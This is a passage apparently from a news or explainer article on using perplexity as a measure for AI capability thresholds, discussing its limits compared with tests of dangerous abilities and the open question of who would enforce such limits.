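where *N* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the *i*th token before seeing it. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a lower figure means better prediction. Developers can calculate this without asking the model to attack anything, so it avoids much of the circle.

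It is a poor substitute for a test of dangerous abilities, though. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. Those methods helped GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 at coding with less training compute, so a threshold based on perplexity alone could miss a similar advance. OpenAI has published figures for its own models, but they come from internal code, and outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would play. Until someone settles that, each company decides how large a step to take. Anthropic, for example, delayed pretraining its new advanced models by six weeks, a decision it says had nothing to do with security incidents.
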